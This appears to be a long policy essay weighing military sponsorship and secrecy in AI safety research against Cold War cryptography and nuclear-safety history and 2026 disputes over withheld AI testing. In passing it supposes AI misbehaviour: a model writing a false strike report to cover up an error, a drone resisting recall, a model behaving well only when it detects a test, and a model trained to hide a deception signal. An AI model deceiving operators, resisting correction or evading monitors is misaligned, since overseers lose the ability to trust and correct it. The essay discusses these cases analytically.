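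Others disagreed. One argued that AICRAFT is basic research, like the work the National Science Foundation funds, so an objection to weapons does not obviously apply to it. Another argued that the Pentagon will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers take its money, and will have less safety expertise if they refuse. The second also argued that asking for a moral AI is a wish rather than a research method, and that the armed forces have a stronger incentive than AI companies to solve alignment because they cannot field a system that pursues hidden objectives.

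The objection depends on the research giving the military something it would not otherwise have. This is doubtful for published work, since an army can read a paper on deceptive models whoever paid for it. It is more plausible for AICRAFT than for most projects, because AE Studio was looking for ideas that would probably go untested elsewhere. But if one of those ideas is good, leaving it untested would be a loss to everyone, not only the military.

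The case against abstaining needs more premises, and the evidence for them is uneven. There is good evidence that deployment goes on regardless. After Google's employees protested, other companies took over its work on drone footage. Kane and Chaudhry report that after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the number of AI suppliers cleared for the department's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. They also report that US forces used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting system, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. But these cases involve companies, and alignment researchers are scarcer than chatbot suppliers, so their refusal might make more difference.

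It is less clear that their refusal would make military systems less safe. It would do so only if the department used what safety researchers find, and a department that lists testing among its blockers may not. The claim that the armed forces can't field unpredictable systems looks weak for the same reason. They would certainly prefer reliable ones, but Hegseth instructed them in his memo to field new models quickly and learn from the failures.

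Both sides also tended to treat refusing the money as refusing to do the research. Someone who turns down DARPA may still study the same question with a civilian grant and publish the answer, which the Pentagon can then read. The dispute therefore matters less for open basic research that other sponsors would fund than for work that needs military data or a military system, which is hard to do without military sponsorship and produces the results most useful to an army.

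### Obeying a commander and protecting everyone

The reader who objected to AICRAFT also pointed out that, whoever funds the research, an AI system can do exactly what its commander wants and still be dangerous to other people. The White House's definition of steerability refers to "a given set of objectives" but doesn't specify whose.

For some problems, military sponsorship makes no difference. Suppose an officer orders a surveillance drone to return early, but in training its software earned a higher score for staying longer. A researcher who cares about obedience and one who cares about public safety would both check whether the software resists or delays when interrupted, change the training so that it gains nothing by carrying on, and repeat the tests in conditions where it has no sign that anyone is watching. The method would work just as well on a parcel delivery drone.

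Suppose the drone's recogniser mistakes a snow-covered bus for an armoured vehicle and a strike follows. An officer then tells an AI system to report that the vehicle was armoured. An obedient model writes the false report, and making it more steerable would only make it better at the cover-up. A model that is safe for everyone refuses, or at least keeps a record that others can find. Researchers who train a model on this example have to mark one response as correct, so they have to choose between obedience and safety for everyone.

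The law narrows the gap, since the White House defines the chain of command as authority exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective", which presumably excludes falsifying a report. But the model would have to recognise that the order was unlawful, often with only the officer's account of the facts. Suppose it receives 10,000 orders, ten of them unlawful, and refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It would refuse nine unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones, so more than nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes. A commander would be tempted to remove the model's ability to refuse. Hegseth's strategy adds to that pressure by requiring models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

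There is also a safety argument for obedience, since a model that decides which orders to follow might one day disobey an order to stop. One possible response is to let a model decline to act but never resist correction, so that a drone could refuse to fire but not refuse to return to base. This would not satisfy someone who fears what the commander will do with the model after correcting it. Research on how to make a system follow instructions is largely the same whoever gives them, but who gives them, and within what limits, is a political choice.

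### Whether safer systems lead to more use

Defence officials say they expect safety work to speed up the use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) describes a policy under which Responsible AI is supposed to speed adoption by overcoming "uncertainty and hesitancy". The division in charge of Responsible AI was meant to accelerate adoption by building trust through rigorous testing, while also "streamlining" regulatory barriers. Widder and colleagues quote a 2022 DARPA call that describes trust as the key to the department's adoption of autonomy and lists faster missions among the benefits. Conversely, Kane and Chaudhry argue that troops bypass systems they do not trust.

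More use is not necessarily bad, but it can cancel out the benefit of safer systems. Suppose a new method cuts the rate of accidents per mission by 20%, and the armed forces respond by flying 50% more missions. The number of accidents changes by a factor of

0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2

so there are 20% more of them. With a 20% improvement, missions can grow by up to 25% before the total starts to rise. The sum leaves out what the extra missions replace. If they replace strikes by crews with worse information, fewer people may die, and if they are strikes that would not otherwise have happened, more will. To settle the matter, researchers would need accident records that armed forces have little reason to publish.

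Some safety results also create new capabilities. If software can warn an operator that an image is too unfamiliar to trust, a commander may send drones out in snow that previously grounded them. Other results should slow deployment, such as evidence that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. These findings protect people only if someone has the power to delay the system. The Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's own testing rules but not those Congress has written into law, so unfavourable safety findings may have the most influence where a statute requires the test.

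## What happened when cryptography and nuclear safety research were secret?

Outsiders can't see secret AI safety research, so they can't compare it with open research. They can compare secret and open work in cryptography and nuclear weapons safety, because governments have released some Cold War papers and several of the people involved have told their stories. In each case it matters who found the problem, who could check it, who could use the answer and how long the process took.

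### Public-key cryptography

In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. Armed forces needed vast numbers of keys and struggled to manage them. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that everyone thought a shared secret was unavoidable, because without one the recipient would know no more than an eavesdropper.

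A wartime report from Bell Telephone changed Ellis's mind. The report, by an unknown author, proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the caller would need no key. In 1970 Ellis proved that something similar was possible in principle for written messages, but he didn't know enough number theory to find a practical method.

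His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends only the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Decrypting it requires the primes, which are very hard to work out from the product.

Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to create a shared key in public. Suppose they openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. One secretly chooses 6, and the other secretly chooses 7. Each raises 3 to the power of their secret number, divides by 17 and sends the remainder:

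3⁶ → 15 and 3⁷ → 11

Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, and again keeps the remainder:

11⁶ → 8 and 15⁷ → 8

Both now have the number 8, which they never sent. With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could try every possibility, so real systems use enormous ones.

Open researchers in the United States found the same methods independently. The table uses the dates of the papers that Ellis lists.

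| Idea | Secret paper | Open paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | Over six years |
| A method based on multiplying primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | About three and a half years |
| Creating a shared key in public | August 1976 | November 1976 | Three months |

The last gap understates GCHQ's lead, because Williamson had the idea well before he wrote it up. Even so, secrecy delayed a usable public method by only a few years, since GCHQ itself had none until late 1973, but it delayed GCHQ's credit for much longer. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), GCHQ published its claim on 1 December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. Whitfield Diffie, who had published the idea with Martin Hellman in 1976, accepted that GCHQ had invented it in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's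 *Going to war over prime numbers*.

Diffie and Hellman, working in the open, also took the idea further by introducing digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. An official US profile, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, describes signatures and public-key cryptography as the foundations of most of the internet's commonly used security protocols. Ellis's history covers only encryption and key exchange. It leaves out specific applications, so it is unclear whether the armed forces benefited much from their head start. Only Ellis's cleared colleagues could check the secret work, but after 1976 any mathematician could try to break the published methods and any company could build them into a product.

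### The Data Encryption Standard

The strongest example in favour of closed research is the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM designed this cipher for commercial use around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, gave technical advice. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

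*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) finally gave the reasons. The design team had known about a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed DES to resist it. Don Coppersmith had been on the team, so he had a stake in its reputation, but readers could check his explanation against the published cipher.

DES scrambles text in sixteen rounds, and in each round it mixes in part of a secret key and then looks up the result in fixed tables. Someone who knows the original text but not the key soon loses track. Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by comparing two messages, a and b. If k is the key and ⊕ marks where two strings of bits differ, then

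(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference going into a table without knowing the key. If the table produces some differences especially often, the attacker can follow a pattern through several rounds and eventually recover the key.

IBM's team chose tables that made such patterns rare. The best pattern that open researchers later found survives two rounds with a probability of 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234. Their attack on the full cipher needs it to survive twelve rounds, or six pairs:

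(35 ÷ 8,192)⁶ ≈ 1 in 160 trillion

The attacker would therefore need about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on the target's own machine, which is impractical. But the margin was not large. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* showed how to break an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to fifteen rounds faster than by trying every key.

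Adi Shamir first publicly demonstrated an attack of this kind in 1989, about 15 years after IBM's team knew of the technique. Everyone who used DES benefited from IBM's knowledge without having to understand why. IBM had kept the technique secret after discussions with the NSA because it worked against many other ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage by its publication.

The Japanese company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, and researchers broke versions of it in 1988 and 1990 using ideas related to those IBM had kept secret. NTT might have designed FEAL differently if IBM had published what it knew.

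The lead held by secret research was also uneven. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui, working in the open, developed linear cryptanalysis, another attack on DES. It needs less text than the differential attack and doesn't require the attacker to choose that text. Coppersmith describes a stricter design rule that would have helped against Matsui's attack, but doesn't recall the team using it. DES finally became unsafe because its key was only 56 bits long, a weakness outsiders had complained about in the 1970s. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days by trying keys one after another.

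### The Clipper chip and the contest to replace DES

In 1993 the US government proposed a chip called Clipper, which would encrypt phone calls but let police with legal authority listen. The chip began each call by sending a copy of that call's key, encrypted so that only the government could read it. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze describes the proposal as highly controversial. The cipher was secret, but the government let five outside experts examine it, and they found no significant risk that anyone would break it by a shortcut.

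The flaw was in the part that carried the government's copy of the key. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype card that used the same system for stored data and email, and published the result as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to check that the government's copy was genuine. There are only 65,536 such checksums, so someone who tried random forgeries would find an acceptable one after about that many attempts, on average. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average to about 4.3 billion. With an accepted forgery, two people could use the government's strong cipher without giving the police a key to read their messages.

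The flaw undermined the feature that set Clipper apart from other encryption, though it did not let a stranger read anyone's messages, and AT&T argued that it would be harder to exploit on live phone calls. One outsider found it about a year after the government announced the chip, without seeing the secret cipher. The five reviewers had been asked about the cipher, and a small panel can easily miss a flaw outside its assignment.

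The government took a different approach when it replaced DES. In 1997 the standards agency NIST invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to enter a contest for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish and explain their designs. NIST accepted fifteen designs in 1998, which gave their inventors a strong incentive to look for flaws in each other's work. Rival cryptographers found a serious weakness in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it.

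NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and, in 2000, a winner designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. The contest took less than five years, not much longer than the process that produced DES. Daemen and Rijmen could design against both differential and linear cryptanalysis because other people had published them. In 2003 the NSA, the agency with the most secret expertise, approved AES for protecting top secret information, even though two foreigners had designed it in public.

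The comparison with DES isn't entirely fair to closed research. There were many more academic cryptographers in 1997 than in 1974, and an open contest held in 1974 might have produced a cipher vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis.

### How a fire could set off a warhead

A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosive, which has to detonate in a precise way to start a nuclear explosion. In an accident, the explosive might detonate at one point and scatter poisonous plutonium. Worse, damaged wiring might send power to the detonators and cause a nuclear explosion.

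From the late 1960s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US warheads, studied burned components. They found that a charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity and that melted solder could reconnect broken wires, though many people had assumed that a fire would simply disable the circuits. Heat could also set off the battery that armed the weapon, according to the National Security Archive (2014), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

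In 1968 the Pentagon set a limit. After an accident, the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation had to be no more than one in a million. By 1972 Sandia had a design that could meet it. Two switches, called strong links, cut off the detonators from outside power. One closes only when it receives a specific coded signal, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight. A third part, the weak link, is meant to fail early in a fire and leave the weapon dead. If an accident has less than a one in a thousand chance of defeating each strong link, and the two fail independently, the chance of defeating both is less than

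0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. The independence matters a great deal. If defeating the first switch left a one in ten chance of defeating the second, the combined risk would be one in 10,000, a hundred times over the limit.

### Sixteen years of warnings

The first bomb with the new system entered service in 1977, but thousands of older weapons didn't have it. In 1974 Sandia's Glenn Fowler had sent the government a letter questioning the safety of weapons on bombers kept ready for take-off. Fowler's colleague Robert Peurifoy and other engineers then showed burned circuit boards to groups of officials. By 1990 they had briefed about 5,000 people, roughly a third of them from outside Sandia.

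Some of the audience were hostile. The National Security Archive quotes a former Sandia scientist who remembered people being "indignant that the labs would blow the whistles on themselves". The Air Force asked a consultant, Harold Smith, to assess the claim that older weapons would behave unpredictably in a severe accident. Smith replied that they would behave predictably, because short circuits would disable them. William Stevens, who had led Sandia's safety work, calls this answer "incredibly naïve" in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). Stevens was hardly neutral, but test results supported him. In an open field, other engineers could have repeated the tests and said publicly who was right.

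The briefings did have some effect. After Sandia briefed the Air Force's inspector general in 1981, bomber bases improved their firefighting and changed how crews started engines on alert. These cheap changes reduced the risk of a fire, but the weapons were still just as vulnerable to one.

In 1990 Congress asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, to review the safety of US nuclear weapons. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found that only 52% of the weapons had the modern safety system and only 25% had an explosive that was much less likely to detonate in a crash. The government had not begun modifying older weapons until 1984. The panel praised the armed forces' care in handling weapons and noted that no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, but it was concerned that serious problems had "remained unattended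 for so many years".

The panel worried most about the SRAM-A, a missile that bombers carried while on alert. Officials had heard warnings about it since 1974. It came off alert in June 1990, after the concerns became public. Two weeks earlier, the Los Angeles Times (1990) had reported that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had given an assurance that a different warhead, the W88, was safe.

Publicity probably helped, but the Cold War was also ending, and Energy Secretary James Watkins had taken up the engineers' concerns in 1989. Secrecy doesn't fully explain the 16-year delay either, since many officials had seen the burned boards. The panel blamed a preference for building new weapons over fixing old ones, and noted that the armed services chaired the groups that reviewed their own weapons. Secrecy made both easier to sustain, because voters and most members of Congress didn't know about the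 problem.

Secret research could also lead to quick action. In the late 1980s, faster computers let the laboratories simulate accidental explosions in three dimensions instead of two. The results showed that some warheads were more dangerous than anyone had thought. The armed forces soon modified some of their nuclear artillery shells, a response the panel called exemplary.

Secrecy also hid decisions about safety from the public. In 1983 the government chose the more sensitive explosive for the W88 warhead, which sits close to rocket fuel that can detonate. With the safer explosive, the Navy would have had to accept slightly less powerful warheads, about 10% less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. Officials judged the safety gain too small to matter. People who lived near submarine bases might have disagreed, but they had no chance to object.

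The panel recommended "red teams" of cleared experts who had not worked on a weapon's design and could take disagreements directly to the secretaries of defence and energy. It also wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who said a weapon was safe. The panel's members were themselves cleared outsiders checking secret work. They didn't propose ending secrecy, but they published most of their report, with the details of individual weapons in a classified section.

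Laboratories had their own interest in safety improvements, which could bring them money for new designs. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a paper for a campaign group, Mello (1995) argued that the quest for perfectly safe weapons "guarantees large appropriations without clear results". Mello wrote that the weapons the United States planned to keep were already fully protected against accidental nuclear explosions and needed no further design changes.

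### Telling the Soviet Union about locks

The United States was more open about preventing unauthorised use. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, visited an airbase where German fighter-bombers carried American nuclear bombs. According to the National Security Archive, Agnew asked the young American on guard what he would do if the pilots tried to take off without permission. When the soldier wasn't sure, Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

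Sandia's engineers developed a lock called a permissive action link, which stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. That December the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would build its own.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that whether countries share nuclear safety technology with their rivals depends on the technology's complexity as well as on political relations. The basic idea of a coded lock can be explained in a sentence, so American officials could pass it on without revealing a circuit diagram or a code. More complex safety methods depend on practical knowledge that engineers pick up by working together. Sharing those methods requires long contact and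 a lot of trust, and each side risks revealing information about its weapons.

Locks were also suited to sharing because Soviet engineers could design and test their own, without having to trust American hardware or claims. The Soviet Union did introduce its own controls, but it's hard to tell how much the speech contributed.

People can also know about a safety device without using it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told the Archive that America's own Minuteman missiles had no locking codes until 1977, more than 14 years after McNaughton's speech.

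### What hindsight leaves out

These comparisons depend on what governments have chosen to release. Ellis writes that cryptographers can normally reveal a secret only once keeping it has no further benefit, so the most valuable discoveries may be the last to appear. After Coppersmith published his account of DES, Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack since. According to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Coppersmith chose not to answer, which leaves open whether he had found one. The NSA could have been decades ahead on other problems without the public record looking much different.

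Agencies also have reasons to release their successes. GCHQ's director published two of Ellis's papers from 1970 to accompany a speech at MIT about access to encrypted data. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* suggests he may have wanted to reaffirm the agency's credentials. According to the National Security Archive, Sandia's film about its safety work, *Always/Never*, gives a milder account than other sources of how officials reacted to the burned boards. Blair said the film left out most of what he told its makers, including examples of how crew members might launch missiles without authority.

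The surviving stories are also a biased sample of the failures. Historians know about Fowler's letter because Sandia's engineers kept pressing for 16 years and eventually won. An engineer who gave a similar warning but gave up after a year of the same resistance may have left only a memo that is still classified.

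## Could classified research replace open AI safety research?

Classified research could take over some AI safety work, such as testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon. It would be a poor substitute for most fundamental research, because many companies and governments build AI and most of them could not read the results.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The balance depends on the kind of work.

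| Kind of work | What secrecy protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for weapons knowledge | Questions and answers that could help someone make a weapon | Outsiders can't tell whether the test is any good |
| Protecting model weights | Details of one company's defences | Fewer people look for holes in them |
| Interpretability | Clues about how to hide something from an inspector | Few people try the method on other models |
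| Alignment methods | Tests that a model might learn to recognise, and any military advantage | Other developers carry on with worse methods |
| General theory | Usually very little | Mistakes last longer and fewer people build on the results |

The case for secrecy is clearest in testing AI models for weapons knowledge. To find out whether a model could help make a nerve agent, testers need questions that go beyond ordinary textbooks, along with the correct answers. Together these might amount to part of a recipe. If testers publish only the score, nobody else can interpret it, because 40% would be alarming on questions about the steps where amateurs usually fail but unremarkable on undergraduate chemistry.

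Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. A company therefore has good reason to hide which employees can access them and what sets off an alarm. It has less reason to hide the general design of its defences. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows how a system works and rely only on keeping the key secret, since designs tend to leak and a design that has survived public attack deserves more trust. The same reasoning applies to defences such as a chip that runs a model without exposing its weights.

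Suppose interpretability researchers at a defence laboratory find an internal signal that is active whenever a model deceives its operator. A hostile supplier who read about it could try to train a model that deceives without producing the signal. Secrecy would delay that, but it would also make it harder for the laboratory to find out whether the signal exists in other companies' models. This check matters because TrojAI's backdoor detectors often failed on unfamiliar models.

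Alignment researchers have an unusual reason to withhold some of their work. Developers train models on text from the web, so a published test may end up in the next model's training data, and the model may then recognise it. But researchers can keep test questions off the web without classifying them. A training method that makes models more honest, by contrast, does little good unless developers use it.

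Secrecy is least useful for general theory. A theorem about the conditions under which training rewards concealment contains no weapon designs or passwords. It might occasionally show how to build a more capable system, which a government could want to keep secret. But officials would struggle to identify such cases in time, because they have to decide on classification before funding the research, when nobody knows what it will find.

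### Three arguments for secrecy

Supporters of secrecy can first argue, correctly, that some details are too dangerous to publish, but those details are only a small part of the field. A paper on testing a model for dangerous knowledge can leave out the test questions, much as a paper on laboratory safety can leave out how to culture anthrax.

A second argument is that publishing safety methods helps adversaries. A technique that stops jamming from confusing an AI agent would improve an enemy's drones as well as one's own. For some research, the reply is that everyone gains if an adversary's AI is less likely to start a fight by accident. American officials once told the Soviet Union about locks on nuclear weapons for a similar reason. The reply is weaker for adversarial robustness. If US forces know how to fool an enemy's target recogniser, they would lose that advantage if someone published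 a fix. In such cases, an army's interests conflict with making AI systems in general more reliable.

Classified research also has to stay secret. If foreign spies steal a classified alignment method, a rival country has it while American universities do not, which is worse than publishing it.

The third argument, and the most persuasive for fundamental research, is that classified programmes can use secret data. Armed forces have records of AI systems failing in places where no university could test them. These records may be the best evidence of how models behave under deliberate attack by a capable enemy. However, findings based on secret data can sometimes be published. A researcher with security clearance could study classified drone footage and publish the finding that a certain kind of model becomes more confident as its images get worse. A security reviewer would have to check that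 the finding did not reveal a weakness in a particular drone, and some findings would fail that check.

### Twenty insiders or 2,000 outsiders

The main scientific argument for openness is that more people can look for mistakes. Suppose an alignment method has a subtle flaw, and each person who reviews it has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If n people review it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

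1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 20 reviewers with security clearances this is about 2%. For 2,000 reviewers it is about 86%. To match the larger group, each of the 20 would need a probability p such that

1 − (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.86

which gives a p of about 9.5%. Each insider would have to be roughly 95 times as likely to find the flaw as an outsider. Being ten times as likely would not come close, since 20 reviewers with a 1% chance each find the flaw only 18% of the time.

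Better access can sometimes make an insider 95 times as likely as an outsider to find a flaw. If the flaw appears only in classified combat records, no number of outsiders will find it. Insiders would also have a large advantage if they could examine a model's weights and training data while outsiders could only type questions to it. Their advantage would be much smaller in checking a mathematical argument, where everything a reviewer needs is on the page. Experiments on published models, which an outsider with enough computing power can repeat, fall in between.

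The calculation overstates the benefit of openness, because very few papers get 2,000 careful readers and those readers are not independent. People who trained in the same departments tend to overlook the same things. If there is a 50% chance that the flaw is of a kind nobody in the field would think to look for, the larger group's chance of finding it falls from 86% to 43%. The cleared group has the same problem, and it may be worse if its members all work in one building.

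AI may reduce the advantage open research gets from having more reviewers. A secret laboratory could run thousands of copies of a model on its own computers to review its work. But copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws, so 2,000 of them may be no more useful than a few independent reviewers. They would also be poorly suited to judging a method meant to reveal whether that same model is deceptive. Software that checks proofs line by line is a stronger substitute for human readers, but people still have to decide whether the theorem proved is the one that matters for safety.

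AI companies already accept that their own staff miss things. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025, the two companies tested each other's publicly available models for problems their own tests might have missed. Both companies had expert staff and full access to their own models.

Another objection to openness is that some reviewers may be enemies. If 10 of the 2,000 readers are hostile and no more skilled than the rest, the chance that one of them finds the flaw is about 1%, far below the chance that a friendly reader does. Real attackers may be better funded and more persistent than the other readers. The most important factor is whether developers can fix a known flaw. They can correct a model that runs on their own servers, but they can't recall one that people have downloaded.

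### Who could use a secret method

Even a perfect secret method would protect only the people allowed to use it. Suppose ten developers in several countries each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and a new alignment method would halve that risk. The chance of at least one accident is:

- about 18% if nobody uses the method (1 − 0.98¹⁰)
- about 16% if three developers with security clearances use it (1 − 0.99³ × 0.98⁷)
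- about 10% if all ten use it (1 − 0.99¹⁰)

If an accident in one place could cause harm worldwide, classifying safety research would therefore give up most of its benefit. People commonly worry about such accidents with very capable AI, but not with a faulty drone, whose victims are mostly nearby.

Even if a method is published, a developer in a hurry may ignore it, and a foreign one may distrust it. A government could instead share the method privately with chosen foreign companies, but they would want to check it for hidden weaknesses and would need most of the details to do so.

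The last argument for openness is that it makes officials more accountable. If a study finds that a model deceives its operators, officials who want to deploy it anyway have to explain themselves if the study is public, but need to persuade only their colleagues if it is secret. Inspectors and congressional committees can read classified reports, but Congress did not ask cleared physicists to review nuclear weapons until 1990, 16 years after engineers had begun warning the government.

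### What the US government withheld in 2026

Events in 2026 provided some evidence for this argument, nearly all of it about testing. In June, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI, a body affiliated with the Commerce Department, to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing the Wall Street Journal). In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

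The centre, since renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research in November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down the findings to please the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had no permanent director.

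Around the start of August, the White House finished what the government calls a voluntary framework for testing AI models before their release. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August lawmakers criticised the administration's approach to AI as "ad-hoc". CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, had asked for the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the organisation's case that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. As the plaintiff, Protect Democracy has an interest in making the framework sound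 important, and it had not seen the text either.

The government released 132 pages of records in September, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy that month.

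The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the attached index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

| Records | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law and internal deliberation |
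| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Presidential communications, deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release | 46 pages | National security, the same cybersecurity law and commercial confidentiality |

The government may have good grounds for some of this secrecy. The messages draw on confidential customer lists, and a foreign intelligence service would like to know which organisations have an unreleased model. Its case for withholding all seven pages of the framework looks weaker. Officials could presumably black out the thresholds for a dangerous result and still publish who does the testing, which kinds of harm they test for and whether a company can appeal. They told Protect Democracy that they could not release any part of any record. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on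 whether this refusal was justified.

### The NSA as a tester

Some of the secrecy arises because the NSA, part of the Department of Defense, has a key role in the voluntary testing programme. In August its deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several models, in what VandeHei compares to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei names no sources for these claims and admits that it is not entirely clear why officials keep the process quiet.

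There is a reasonable case for using the NSA. VandeHei judges that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to attack the most advanced models in search of weaknesses. The NSA has tens of thousands of people at its headquarters, while CAISSI's whole budget would pay for perhaps a few dozen specialists. The NSA's testers might well have the large advantage over outsiders that the calculation requires, at least in testing a model's ability to break into computers. No public evidence suggests that they have a similar advantage in working out what goals a model has learned.

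The withheld reports and rules concern testing, rather than research into why models behave as they do. They aren't evidence that the US government has classified alignment research, and DARPA still requires the university teams in AI Forge to open-source their results.

Secret testing can nevertheless slow open research. Scientists use test results, such as those on TrojAI's public leaderboard, to learn which failures need explaining. If the NSA found that a model behaved well only when it detected a test, alignment researchers would urgently want to know. How to test a model properly is also a research problem, and outside researchers can't improve methods that are kept secret.

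### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 the NSA's secrecy extended to cryptography research at AI companies, where researchers were testing their own models. In *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to stop this work. Any later research was to go to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA.

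Anthropic had published similar research a few months before. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so cryptographers could learn from the published work with little benefit to criminals.

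The later discoveries did affect systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

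They neither confirmed nor denied that the NSA had asked for a pause. VandeHei reports that the administration did ask, that it is unclear whether every company agreed, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA denied slowing AI on 8 December. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the same day that the agency would not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The request is therefore likely but unconfirmed.

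A government might ask researchers to be careful in disclosing a weakness, or to slow their research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser calls careful disclosure essential when people need time to protect themselves, but opposes slowing research because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the distinction between disclosure and research doesn't depend on that.

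The case for withholding the details is strong. An attacker could use them at once, while banks and governments will need years to replace their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their own replacement forward to the first half of 2027. Replacement encryption already exists, so users can protect themselves without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old encryption. Secrecy should also become less necessary as they switch.

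The case for a pause is weaker. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and VandeHei reports that Google had made some progress too. They may not have found the same weaknesses, but this suggests that any laboratory with a comparable model could make such discoveries. The time gained from a pause in the United States would then last only until a foreign laboratory caught up, which would take longer if foreign laboratories are well behind and cannot steal the results. The NSA may also have wanted to preserve weaknesses that help it read other countries' messages. Its public advice counts against that, because on 2 December it urged that the move to post-quantum cryptography in national security systems be sped up immediately.

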